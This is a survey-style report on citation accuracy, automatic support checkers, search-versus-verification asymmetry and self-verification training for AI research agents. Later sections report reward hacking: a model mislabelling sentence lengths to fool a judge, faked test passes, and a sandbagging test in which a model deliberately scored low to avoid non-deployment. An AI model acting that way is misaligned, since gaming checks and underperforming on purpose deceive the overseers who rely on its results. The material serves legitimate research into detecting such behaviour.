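### How often do cited sources support the claim?

Several recent audits have compared cited claims with their sources. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) tested the August 2025 versions of public answer engines and of deep research agents, which search at length and write reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with the same kind of search system. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined claims an agent made throughout its research as well as in its final report. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covered citations in answers to biomedical research questions.

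| Audit | Sample | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 303 questions | A language model, whose verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with people's in 100 checks | 21% to 69% of citations did not support the statement |
| Onweller and colleagues | 130 questions, 14 models | A language model, adjusted after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements | For the 11 commercial models, 23% to 61% of cited claims failed the check |
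| Zhan and colleagues | 100 difficult questions, six agents | Automatic checks that were 95.2% and 87.3% accurate on two standard tests | 22% to 32% of claims were fabricated or cited to the wrong source |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations to existing sources, three models | Two language models, grading separately | 15.9% or 10.6% of citations were to the wrong paper, depending on the grader |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Zhan and colleagues chose most of their questions from those on which two other agents had hallucinated most, and a quarter of the questions had no answer, so their figures don't show how agents perform in ordinary use. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failures may be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover. None of the audits includes the newest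 models, which may do better.

Easier questions or a different grader can also give more favourable results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

Comparisons within an audit are more informative. In Onweller and colleagues' test, 100% of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a relevant page, but only 48% of its cited claims passed the fact check. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 99%, 96% and 77%. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the page supports the claim.

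More searching made citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through three open-source research systems whose agents pass information to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source it had relied on. An unsupported citation therefore doesn't always mean that the system lacked evidence.

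Most agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, but an AI-Q component that summarised several at once made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences. The researchers then told the assembling agent to avoid uncited information and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5 percentage points. The automatic grader agreed with human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain.

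There is less evidence on medicine and law. *OpenBioRQ* covers research questions, not advice to patients. The rates mentioned earlier from Magesh and colleagues for legal research tools cover all hallucinations, so they don't measure bad citations separately.

### How accurate are automatic support checkers?

These audits rely on automatic checkers because people can't read thousands of sources. A checker usually splits an answer into claims and tests whether the text cited for each claim supports it. Some checkers are small models trained to detect whether one text implies another. Others are general language models given written instructions.

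Whether a citation passes a check depends partly on the checker's instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes a prompt that passes a source if it supports "some key points" of a statement, so a statement can pass with only partial support. In *OpenBioRQ*, the main grader rated 37.4% of citations as fully supporting their claims and another 46.7% as partly supporting them. A checker that required full support would pass 37% of these citations, while one that accepted partial support would pass 84%.

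Goo and colleagues compared five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled. Here β and α are the shares of supported and unsupported claims that a checker accepts:

| Checker | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.03 |

AttrScore accepts nearly half of the unsupported claims, while DeBERTa rejects three quarters of the supported ones. When the researchers ran all five checkers on the same agents' answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. A reported rate of unsupported citations is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the checker.

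We also can't simply use the table to correct the rate, because DeBERTa's error rates there don't carry over to the agents' answers. If they did, it would have flagged at least 75% of the citations, even if every one were good. It flagged at most about 18%, so those citations must have been easier for it to judge than the test pairs.

The checkers also flagged different citations. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

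A checker can even miss a plain contradiction. Abbas and colleagues tried a small checker on the answers from their number-swapping test, and it could not tell which claims came from memory and which came from the passages (average AUROC 0.51). They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a source that agrees with it. That may happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the original number from every passage. The checker failed to detect that the numbers in the claims from memory differed from the numbers in the passages.

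Goo and colleagues found that three of the checkers were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed mainly in how high a score they required to count a claim as supported. A developer can therefore choose the threshold using citations that people have labelled as unsupported. With 99 such citations, the developer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so the rule has at least a 90% chance of flagging it.

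The guarantee depends on that resemblance. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using passages that were fairly easy to reject. On harder cases, where the passage was on the right subject but didn't support the claim, the rule caught only 37% of unsupported citations instead of 90%. Setting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more good citations that the system has flagged.

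## When is an answer easier to check than to find?

A citation checker checks only the passage it is given, while a verifier that can run its own searches can also look for evidence that would rule the answer out. This is the best case for self-verification, because a model can check its own answer well if the check adds new evidence that would be different if the answer were wrong. Such a check can also be quick, since some answers take a long search to find but only a few look-ups to confirm.

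### Questions with several conditions

Suppose someone asks which novel came out in the 1970s, is set on a Scottish island, was written by a former vet and won a prize that no longer exists. Probably no page mentions all four facts, so an agent might have to go through lists of discontinued prizes and read about dozens of authors. Once it has a candidate title, it needs only four look-ups to check it, one for each condition.

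Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it. Filling in a Sudoku grid takes many attempts, but checking a finished one is trivial. Answers to the roughly 1,200 questions in the BrowseComp test are also easier to check than to find, since finding one often requires an agent to browse hundreds of websites.

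An easy check can still be a weak one. Suppose one in ten wrong novels meets any given condition, independently of the others. A wrong novel picked at random then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting all four. But an agent that found the novel by searching for island stories by former vets has already used two of the conditions. Only the date and the prize are left to test it, and a wrong novel has a 1 in 100 chance of passing both.

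Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared the effort of finding and checking answers by counting how often three open models called a search tool. Each model first searched for an answer. Then, with different instructions, it searched for evidence on whether a candidate answer met the question's conditions and gave that candidate a confidence score. The table shows the average number of calls per question.

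| Test | GLM-4.5: find | GLM-4.5: check | Qwen3-2507: find | Qwen3-2507: check | K2: find | K2: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| Chinese BrowseComp | 48.3 | 9.0 | 18.8 | 9.7 | 38.2 | 6.3 |
| GAIA | 17.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 needed about four times as many calls to find a candidate answer as to check one. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, K2 needed almost as many calls to check an answer as to find one. The researchers judged that finding and checking were about equally hard on another test, xbench-DeepSearch, and didn't use a verifier there.

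A verifier might make few calls because it gives up early, so its effect on accuracy matters more than the number of calls it makes. When GLM-4.5 answered each of 100 BrowseComp questions eight times, its most common answer was right 35.7% of the time. Answering 32 times raised accuracy to 40.8% but took about 560 more calls per question. Checking the original eight answers, and giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores, raised accuracy to 45% with only about 100 more calls per question. With 100 questions, the gap between 40.8% and 45% could be chance, but K2 showed the same pattern.

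The verifier still missed many correct answers. At least one of GLM-4.5's 32 attempts was right for 67% of the questions, but the researchers' final system, which also searched for longer in each attempt, got only 54% right. Tongyi DeepResearch was designed for long searches but was a poor verifier, so the researchers had GLM-4.5 check its answers instead. This combination scored 69%, compared with 43% for a single attempt by Tongyi DeepResearch.

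### Checking one condition at a time

A single confidence score can hide which conditions a candidate meets. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, therefore had the model judge each condition separately. One model does all the work:

1. It splits the question into sub-questions, one for each requirement.
2. It searches for an answer and proposes a candidate.
3. It searches for evidence on each sub-question and marks it "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".
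4. The system scores the candidate by the share of sub-questions marked "supported".
5. If the score is perfect, the system returns the candidate. Otherwise the model searches for another one, and after a fixed number of attempts the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

The sub-questions stay the same for every candidate, so the model can't adjust its standard to suit the latest one. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 564 questions from four sets, allowing up to four attempts. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini. Every method except the first used the same four attempts.

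| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | $0.11 |
| Most common answer | 60.1% | $0.41 |
| One overall score from a check | 64.7% | $0.59 |
| Highest confidence reported during the search | 65.8% | $0.41 |
| New answer written from all four | 66.3% | $0.48 |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | $0.45 |

FineVerify raised accuracy by 8.2 points over a single attempt, but most of that gain came from having several candidates and a reasonable way to choose between them. Its lead over the next best method was about six questions, which could easily be chance. With Gemini 3 Flash, the two methods were nearly tied, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

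The advantage grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. The smaller model overtook GPT-5 at 12 attempts. The other methods improved more slowly or levelled off.

Finding a correct answer was the main limit on that test. With four attempts, GPT-5-mini found at least one correct answer for 122 of the 200 questions, and FineVerify picked a correct one for 121 of them. FineVerify always returns its best candidate, so it gave wrong answers to the other 78 questions. A system could instead decline to answer when no candidate has full support, but declining would not raise its accuracy score in this experiment.

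Accuracy can depend heavily on how the system treats missing evidence. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, almost to the level of a single attempt. In a sample of five wrong candidates, the model marked 43% of sub-questions "supported", 52% "not found" and only 5% "contradicted". This suggests that many wrong candidates get a perfect or nearly perfect score if missing evidence counts in their favour, and the search ends at the first perfect score. Giving "not found" half credit made little difference.

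In a small sample, human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the judgements for each model. They also found that the sub-questions matched the original question in 59 of 60 cases. In the other case, the model split "nominated twice" for an award into two separate nominations and described one as being for a "second" award.

The separate judgements also helped the researchers find mistakes in the test itself, because a single score would not have shown which condition to investigate. They looked for official answers that failed a condition and for questions on which several candidates had full support, and confirmed ten errors among the 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. One question assumed that the writer of an article about *The Little Mermaid* had won an architecture medal, but a different person with the same name had won it. Another asked for a book about an addictive substance made from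 a flower, and two books by the same author fitted the description.

FineVerify's developers corrected the questions before calculating the main results, which could have favoured their method. But FineVerify also raised accuracy from 53.3% to 64.0% on 150 other questions that they left unchanged.

### Checking only the doubtful steps

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea but aimed their questions at likely mistakes in the search. They collected 555 errors from failed searches and sorted them into types, such as relying on the wrong source or drawing a conclusion too early. Their system, DeepVerifier, summarises what an agent did and compares the summary with this list. It then writes up to three follow-up questions, such as whether a particular figure appears in a particular source. An agent looks up the answers, and a judge uses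 them to rate the original answer from 1 to 4.

The researchers tested DeepVerifier on web questions from GAIA, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing both the original search and the check. Their published percentages imply that 48 of the 90 answers were right, which makes it possible to work out the acceptance rates:

| Version | Right answers accepted (β) | Wrong answers accepted (α) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
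| Full system | 0.79 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Without targeted questions | 0.94 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Without looking anything up | 1.00 | 0.86 | 57% |

Without a check, 53% of the answers were right, so a verifier that didn't look anything up added very little. The version without targeted questions could search the web, but it tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original errors, as the image models did earlier. The full system had an F1 score of 73.2, compared with 61.5 for this version. F1 combines the share of wrong answers that were rejected with the share of rejections that were justified.

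The full system also rejected about a fifth of the right answers, which limited the benefit of sending rejected answers back for another attempt. On the full GAIA set, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round and then slipped to 59%. After the early rounds, the agent corrected few wrong answers, but the verifier kept rejecting some right ones, and the agent sometimes replaced those with wrong answers.

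### Where checking is no easier

These results come mostly from questions that, unlike many ordinary ones, have short, definite answers. BrowseComp questions, for example, are supposed to have a single, indisputable answer, which makes a candidate answer unusually easy to confirm.

Suppose an agent reports that no trial has tested a certain drug in children. No single page is likely to confirm this, and the value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to find such a trial. If there is a 50% chance that a trial exists, and the search would find it 80% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to

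(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Repeating the search with the same terms would barely lower the chance of a missed trial any further, because the second search would probably miss the same one. To get that chance below 1%, the agent would need a search that finds about 99% of such trials. A nearly complete register would help, as it did when the clerk of the appeals court checked for *Varghese* in electronic records going back to 2010.

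Lists have a similar problem, because an agent can check each item on a list without learning what is missing. A second search can give a rough estimate of how many items are missing. If one search finds 40 items, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the second search found three quarters of the first list. If the searches are independent, the second search probably found about three quarters of all the items, so there should be about 67. The two searches found 60 different items, which leaves about seven missing. But if both searches tend to find the same well-known items, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Zhao and colleagues tested FineVerify on questions with single answers, so their tests don't cover this problem.

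Sources can also disagree. The answer to one BrowseComp-Plus question had to be a mosque with an interior of more than 400,000 square feet, and the official answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid in India. Wikipedia gave its interior as about 248,000 square feet, while a blog and another source gave about 430,000. FineVerify marked the size condition "not found", the same label it uses when there is no evidence. More searching might find more sources for each figure, but the verifier would still have to decide which to trust.

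Sometimes the evidence exists but the verifier can't reach it. One question depended on whether Finland was among the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per person in 2023. The OECD's web page showed 2022 figures unless the reader changed the year with an on-screen control. The verifier couldn't operate the control, so it marked the condition "not found" even though Finland was the right answer.

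Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Wei's examples are an essay full of factual statements and the advice to "eat only bison and broccoli", which might take years to test. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does much the same for code.

### Checks that work whoever found the answer

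A clever method can also make an answer easier to check. For example, there is a way to check the product of two large matrices, or grids of numbers, much faster than multiplying them again, no matter who or what produced the answer. This contradicts Zeng and colleagues, who describe matrix multiplication as about as hard to check as to do.

The check is an example of program checking, which Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed as an alternative to proving that a program is correct for every possible input. A program checker tests the answer to one input at a time. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, it has to meet two requirements:

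- If the program is correct on every input, the checker always accepts its answer.
- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with very high probability.

If this answer is right but the program would get another input wrong, the definition allows the checker to either accept or reject the answer.

Ragab (2016), in *Checking Matrix Multiplication*, explains a check that uses random numbers. Suppose a program has to multiply B by C and returns A:

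| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| C | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| A, the program's answer | 19, 22 | 44, 51 |

The correct second row is 43, 50, so the program has made two errors. The checker doesn't know this. It picks a random list *v* containing only the numbers 1 and −1, and tests whether

A*v* = B(C*v*)

To multiply a matrix by *v*, it multiplies the numbers in each row by the corresponding numbers in *v* and adds the results. If *v* is (1, 1), the calculation is:

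- C*v* = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- B(C*v*) = (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)
- A*v* = (19 + 22, 44 + 51) = (41, 95)

The second numbers differ, so the answer must be wrong. If *v* had been (1, −1), the two errors would have cancelled out, so both sides would have come to (−3, −7) and the checker would have missed them.

A wrong answer can pass with at most half of the possible lists. Changing the sign of the number in *v* that matches a given wrong number in A changes the difference between the two sides, so the difference can't be zero both before and after. The lists therefore form pairs, and the wrong answer fails with at least one list in each pair.

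A correct answer always passes, and a wrong answer has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, whatever the error. If the checker picks a new random list each time, the checks are independent, so a wrong answer has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 checks. Repeated checks by a language model lack this independence.

The check is fast because it never multiplies B by C. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while one check takes about three million and 20 checks take about 60 million. The check also uses only simple arithmetic, whereas faster ways to multiply matrices can be complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes.

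Some negative answers can be checked in a similar way, but not all. A grant summary on Grantome gives the example of a program that has to decide whether two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) are the same network with different labels. If the answer is yes, the program can show which points correspond so that the checker can compare the lines, but it has nothing comparable to show if the answer is no.

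The checker can test a "no" by secretly choosing one of the graphs, shuffling its labels and asking the program whether the result matches the first graph. If the graphs are different, a correct program can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker chose, so the program's answer has only a 50% chance of fitting that choice. After 20 rounds, a wrong "no" would again survive less than one time in a million. There is no obvious way to use this method to test a claim that a study doesn't exist.

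### Proofs that a small program can check

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq extend this kind of check to mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so the user has to trust the kernel but not the author of the proof.

An AI system can safely search until a proof passes a proof assistant's kernel, because a kernel that works correctly accepts no invalid proofs. Even after thousands of failed attempts, the first proof it accepts will be valid. Most verifiers, by contrast, let through many errors when correct candidates are rare.

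AI-written formal proofs are therefore the clearest case where separating search from checking has worked. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a learned search with Lean to solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They cite AlphaProof Nexus and AxiomProver as taking this approach further in 2026.

A much simpler proof shows how the check works. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the work of a GLM-5.2 agent that had to complete a Coq proof that n + m = m + n for all whole numbers from zero upwards. Part of the proof required showing that k = k + 0 for every number k. People find this obvious, but Coq requires a proof.

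The agent used induction, which means proving the claim for zero and then showing that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For the second part, it could assume k = k + 0 and had to show that

k + 1 = (k + 0) + 1

It told Coq to replace k with k + 0. Coq did this on both sides, which produced

(k + 0) + 1 = ((k + 0) + 0) + 1

The agent's next instruction required the two sides to be identical. They weren't, so Coq rejected the proof and reported the line with the error. The theorem was true, but this attempt hadn't proved it. On its second attempt, the agent removed the "+ 1" from both sides, which left exactly what it had assumed, and Coq accepted the proof.

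### Does the formal statement mean what the user meant?

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what someone wanted to prove. Saldivar and Slivinski give the example of reading "at most" as "at least". If an engineer wants proof that a program uses at most 100 megabytes of memory, and an AI system writes "at least 100 megabytes" in the formal statement, the kernel may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

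A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. It is easy to prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because no even prime is greater than 2. An AI system that accidentally adds an impossible condition to a difficult theorem could prove the altered statement in the same way, without proving the original theorem.

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This usually takes less work than reading the proof, though the statement may rely on definitions that also need checking. A second language model could make the comparison, but it might misread the question in the same way as the first.

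Many questions have no obvious formal version. For these, Saldivar and Slivinski propose Theoria, a system that borrows some of the discipline of a proof assistant. It rewrites an answer as a series of lists, each showing what the argument has established so far. Each change from one list to the next needs a justification, which must be a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Language models then judge whether the justification covers the whole change. For example, going from x² = 3x to x = 3 assumes that x isn't zero. If the argument hasn't established this, the models should reject the step.

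The researchers tested the method on 95 proofs with deliberate errors. Judges using it caught 94.7% of the errors, compared with 83.2% for judges that assessed each proof as a whole. The difference was largest for hidden assumptions, where judges using the method caught 90.6%, compared with 62.5%. The method also helped judges catch invented citations, but it made no difference for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in an ordinary proof.

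On 185 expert-level questions, Theoria accepted 105 answers, of which 91.4% were right. Ordinary language-model judges reached similar precision when they accepted a similar number of answers, though they made mistakes on different questions than Theoria did. Theoria's steps may be easier for a person to review, but they lack a kernel's guarantee because a language model still judges each one.

### Tests that an agent designs for itself

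GLM-5.2 could use Coq as a decisive test, but in most tasks an agent has to decide for itself what to test. Luo and colleagues give an example in which an agent had to write a script that waits for a database to start. The agent tried its script on an address with an explicit port number, and the error showed that the script was treating part of the address as the database's name. The agent then replaced the faulty code and tested the script again.

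Luo and colleagues measured how reliable such tests are by running ten models on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model tried every task three times. Language-model judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded the result of the checks it ran next. The researchers then recreated the solution as it stood at that point and ran it through the official tests, which the agent had not seen.

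The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time, even though their basic instructions didn't tell them to. On average, these checks caught 61.4% of wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of correct ones. Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. The table shows the averages and the results for five of the models.

| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions caught | Passed solutions correct | Caught errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
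|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did. A pass from Qwen3.5-9B multiplied the odds that its solution was correct by about 3, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.5. But a pass from Qwen3.5-9B was much less trustworthy than one from GPT-5.5, because so few of its solutions were correct to begin with. GPT-5.5 was also far better at repairing the errors it caught.

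The work agents did after their first complete solution still raised the share of correct solutions by an average of 25.4 percentage points. When a check reported an error, there was a real one 92.7% of the time, so a reported error was much better evidence that a solution was wrong than a pass was that it was right.

Passes were weak evidence partly because the study counted any check of a real requirement, however narrow. An agent could record a pass by confirming that a file existed, without testing its contents. An agent can also misread the task and then write a test based on the same misunderstanding. The measurements also have some error, since the judges' labels fully matched human-reviewed ones in only 77% to 87% of cases in a small sample.

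A developer can check a test by running it on a deliberately broken copy of the solution. If the broken copy also passes, the test can't detect that fault, so passing the test is no evidence that the original is free of it.

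## Can a system be trained to check itself?

The agents in Luo and colleagues' experiment already checked their work routinely, but not very well. Several groups have tried to improve such checks with reinforcement learning. What a model learns depends on what earns the reward, and it is easy to reward the wrong thing.

### Rewarding a check for being right

If a model is rewarded whenever it judges its own answer correct, it earns the most reward by approving everything. Letting the model design its own test doesn't help if it is rewarded when its answer passes, because it can write an easier test. The model has to be rewarded for judging accurately whether the answer has faults, so during training something other than its own verdict has to establish whether the answer was right.

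Even this reward can favour approving everything. If the model earns a point for each accurate verdict, its average reward is

πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)

where π is again the share of answers that are correct. The verifier in the first example (β = 0.9, α = 0.3) checked answers of which 60% were correct. It would earn 0.82 on average, compared with 0.60 for approving everything. If 90% of the answers were correct, it would earn 0.88, and approving everything would earn 0.90. The check would still be useful, because it would raise precision from 90% to 96%, but training would favour dropping it. Training therefore needs plenty of wrong answers, and these become scarcer as the model gets better at answering.

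Another conflict arises when the same model both finds and checks answers. If the model loses its reward for an answer when it reports a fault in it, training favours not reporting faults.

### Grading its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write mathematical proofs and grade them. The proofs were in ordinary language, so a proof assistant couldn't check them. Before the model learned to grade its own work, it tended to grade its proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors.

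The design has three parts:

- **Verifier.** It lists the faults in a proof and grades it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and theirs.
- **Meta-verifier.** It checks whether the faults that the verifier lists are real and justify the grade. Without it, a verifier could give a bad proof the right grade, invent the faults and still earn the full reward. Mathematicians graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms to train the meta-verifier, and the researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.
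- **Generator.** It writes a proof, then criticises and grades it in the same way as the verifier.

The verifier's criticisms rose in average quality from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's score was also part of the verifier's reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

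As long as the generator kept to the required format, its reward was

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-criticism

The verifier grades the proof. The accuracy of the self-grade is 1 minus the difference between the generator's grade and the verifier's. The table shows the total reward when the self-criticism gets full marks.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator grades it 1 | Generator grades it 0.5 | Generator grades it 0 |
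|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

If a proof is fatally flawed, the generator receives no reward for rating it perfect and 0.24 for reporting the flaw. Reporting the flaw doesn't reduce the first part of the reward, because that part depends only on the verifier's grade. The reward for a correct proof is still far higher, so the best strategy is to find and fix any faults before replying.

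However, the generator doesn't need much confidence to give its own proof a grade of 1. Suppose a proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, with a 60% chance of being perfect. The self-grading part of the reward then averages 0.144 for a grade of 1, 0.12 for 0.5 and 0.096 for 0. A self-grade of 1 may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

Mathematicians supplied the outside signal at first, but automatic labels replaced them in the last two rounds of training. The system ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no review found a real fault, the system labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if a proof's only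 error was one the verifier consistently misses, the system would label the proof correct, and the next round of training would teach the verifier to accept that error.

On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the generator used its own grades to pick the best of 32 proofs, and the chosen proofs scored much higher than the average proof. However, the scores came from the verifier used to train the generator, so errors that both miss would not lower them.

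Human experts provided stronger evidence when they graded the model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the highest human score was 90. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds.

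The proofs of the fully solved problems passed every check. On the other problems, the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. But in Huang and Yang's system, most proofs that passed five checks on a difficult set of problems were completely wrong. The comparison favours training the verifier, although the models and problems differed. The skill extended to new competition problems, but the tests were all in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid.

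### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI has tried to separate the two rewards completely. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession" that states what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any doubts or conflicts that came up.

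A second model judges the confession only on its honesty, and the verdict doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more for admitting it.

Because the judge can be fooled, it isn't obvious that an honest confession will earn more reward than a false one. Barak and colleagues consider a hard programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking well enough to pass the tests, so faking earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half of the time. But an honest confession can point to the exact place where the program cheats, so the judge can easily confirm it. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half of the time, the model earns more reward by confessing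 than by denying.

This uses the same asymmetry as a search whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. The judge needs to confirm only one fault the model has pointed out, instead of ruling out every possible fault in the answer.

The researchers tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that had a different number of words. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy kept rising and eventually came close to 100%. In one example, the model labelled its sentences as 12 or 18 words long, then reported in its confession that the counts were wrong.

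Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that its misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, the confessions changed little, so training doesn't seem to have added many false admissions.

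Results varied between tests and got worse on one, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In that test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the confessions counted as failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but an admission without the reason would leave a developer thinking that the model was merely weak at the task.

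The judge model provides the outside signal here, and it doesn't need to know the right answers, so developers can use the method on any training task, not just on specially designed tests. But a judge without the answer can't teach a model to spot a false belief that neither of them recognises. The researchers found that models were more likely to leave out a failure when it came from confusion than when it was intentional. For example, a model that had learned *Varghese* as a real case would not confess that the case was fake.

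Confessions also differ from checks in a fresh context because the model writes them with its answer, reasoning and earlier internal computations available. Barak and colleagues think this access might make the reports more accurate. In the software-repair experiment described earlier, however, models judged their patches less accurately in the same conversation than in a fresh one, though they had no special training in honest reporting. Barak and colleagues say they hope to test the effect of access directly by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's.

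A confession may also miss faults that its fixed format doesn't cover. When another model had to detect what had influenced an answer, such as a hint or a bias, it often did worse with the confession than with the original model's written reasoning, though the confession helped in some tests. The detection tests weren't a perfect match for a method designed to report wrongdoing.

### Judging evidence during a search

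When a judge checks a mathematical proof or looks for broken instructions, it has most of the evidence in front of it. A search agent also has to decide which documents to use, and rewarding only the final answer doesn't teach it to cite them properly. Two designs add a reward for handling the evidence well.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERITAS. The paper first tests whether the reasoning that search agents write after each search follows from the documents they have just retrieved. Search-R1's reasoning did so in only 56% of cases on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. For another agent, DeSA-7B, the figure was 16%, even though the two agents answered about equally many questions correctly.

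VERITAS adds a small bonus to Search-R1's usual reward. In the version with the highest accuracy, the formula was

reward = 1 × correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning that follows from the documents

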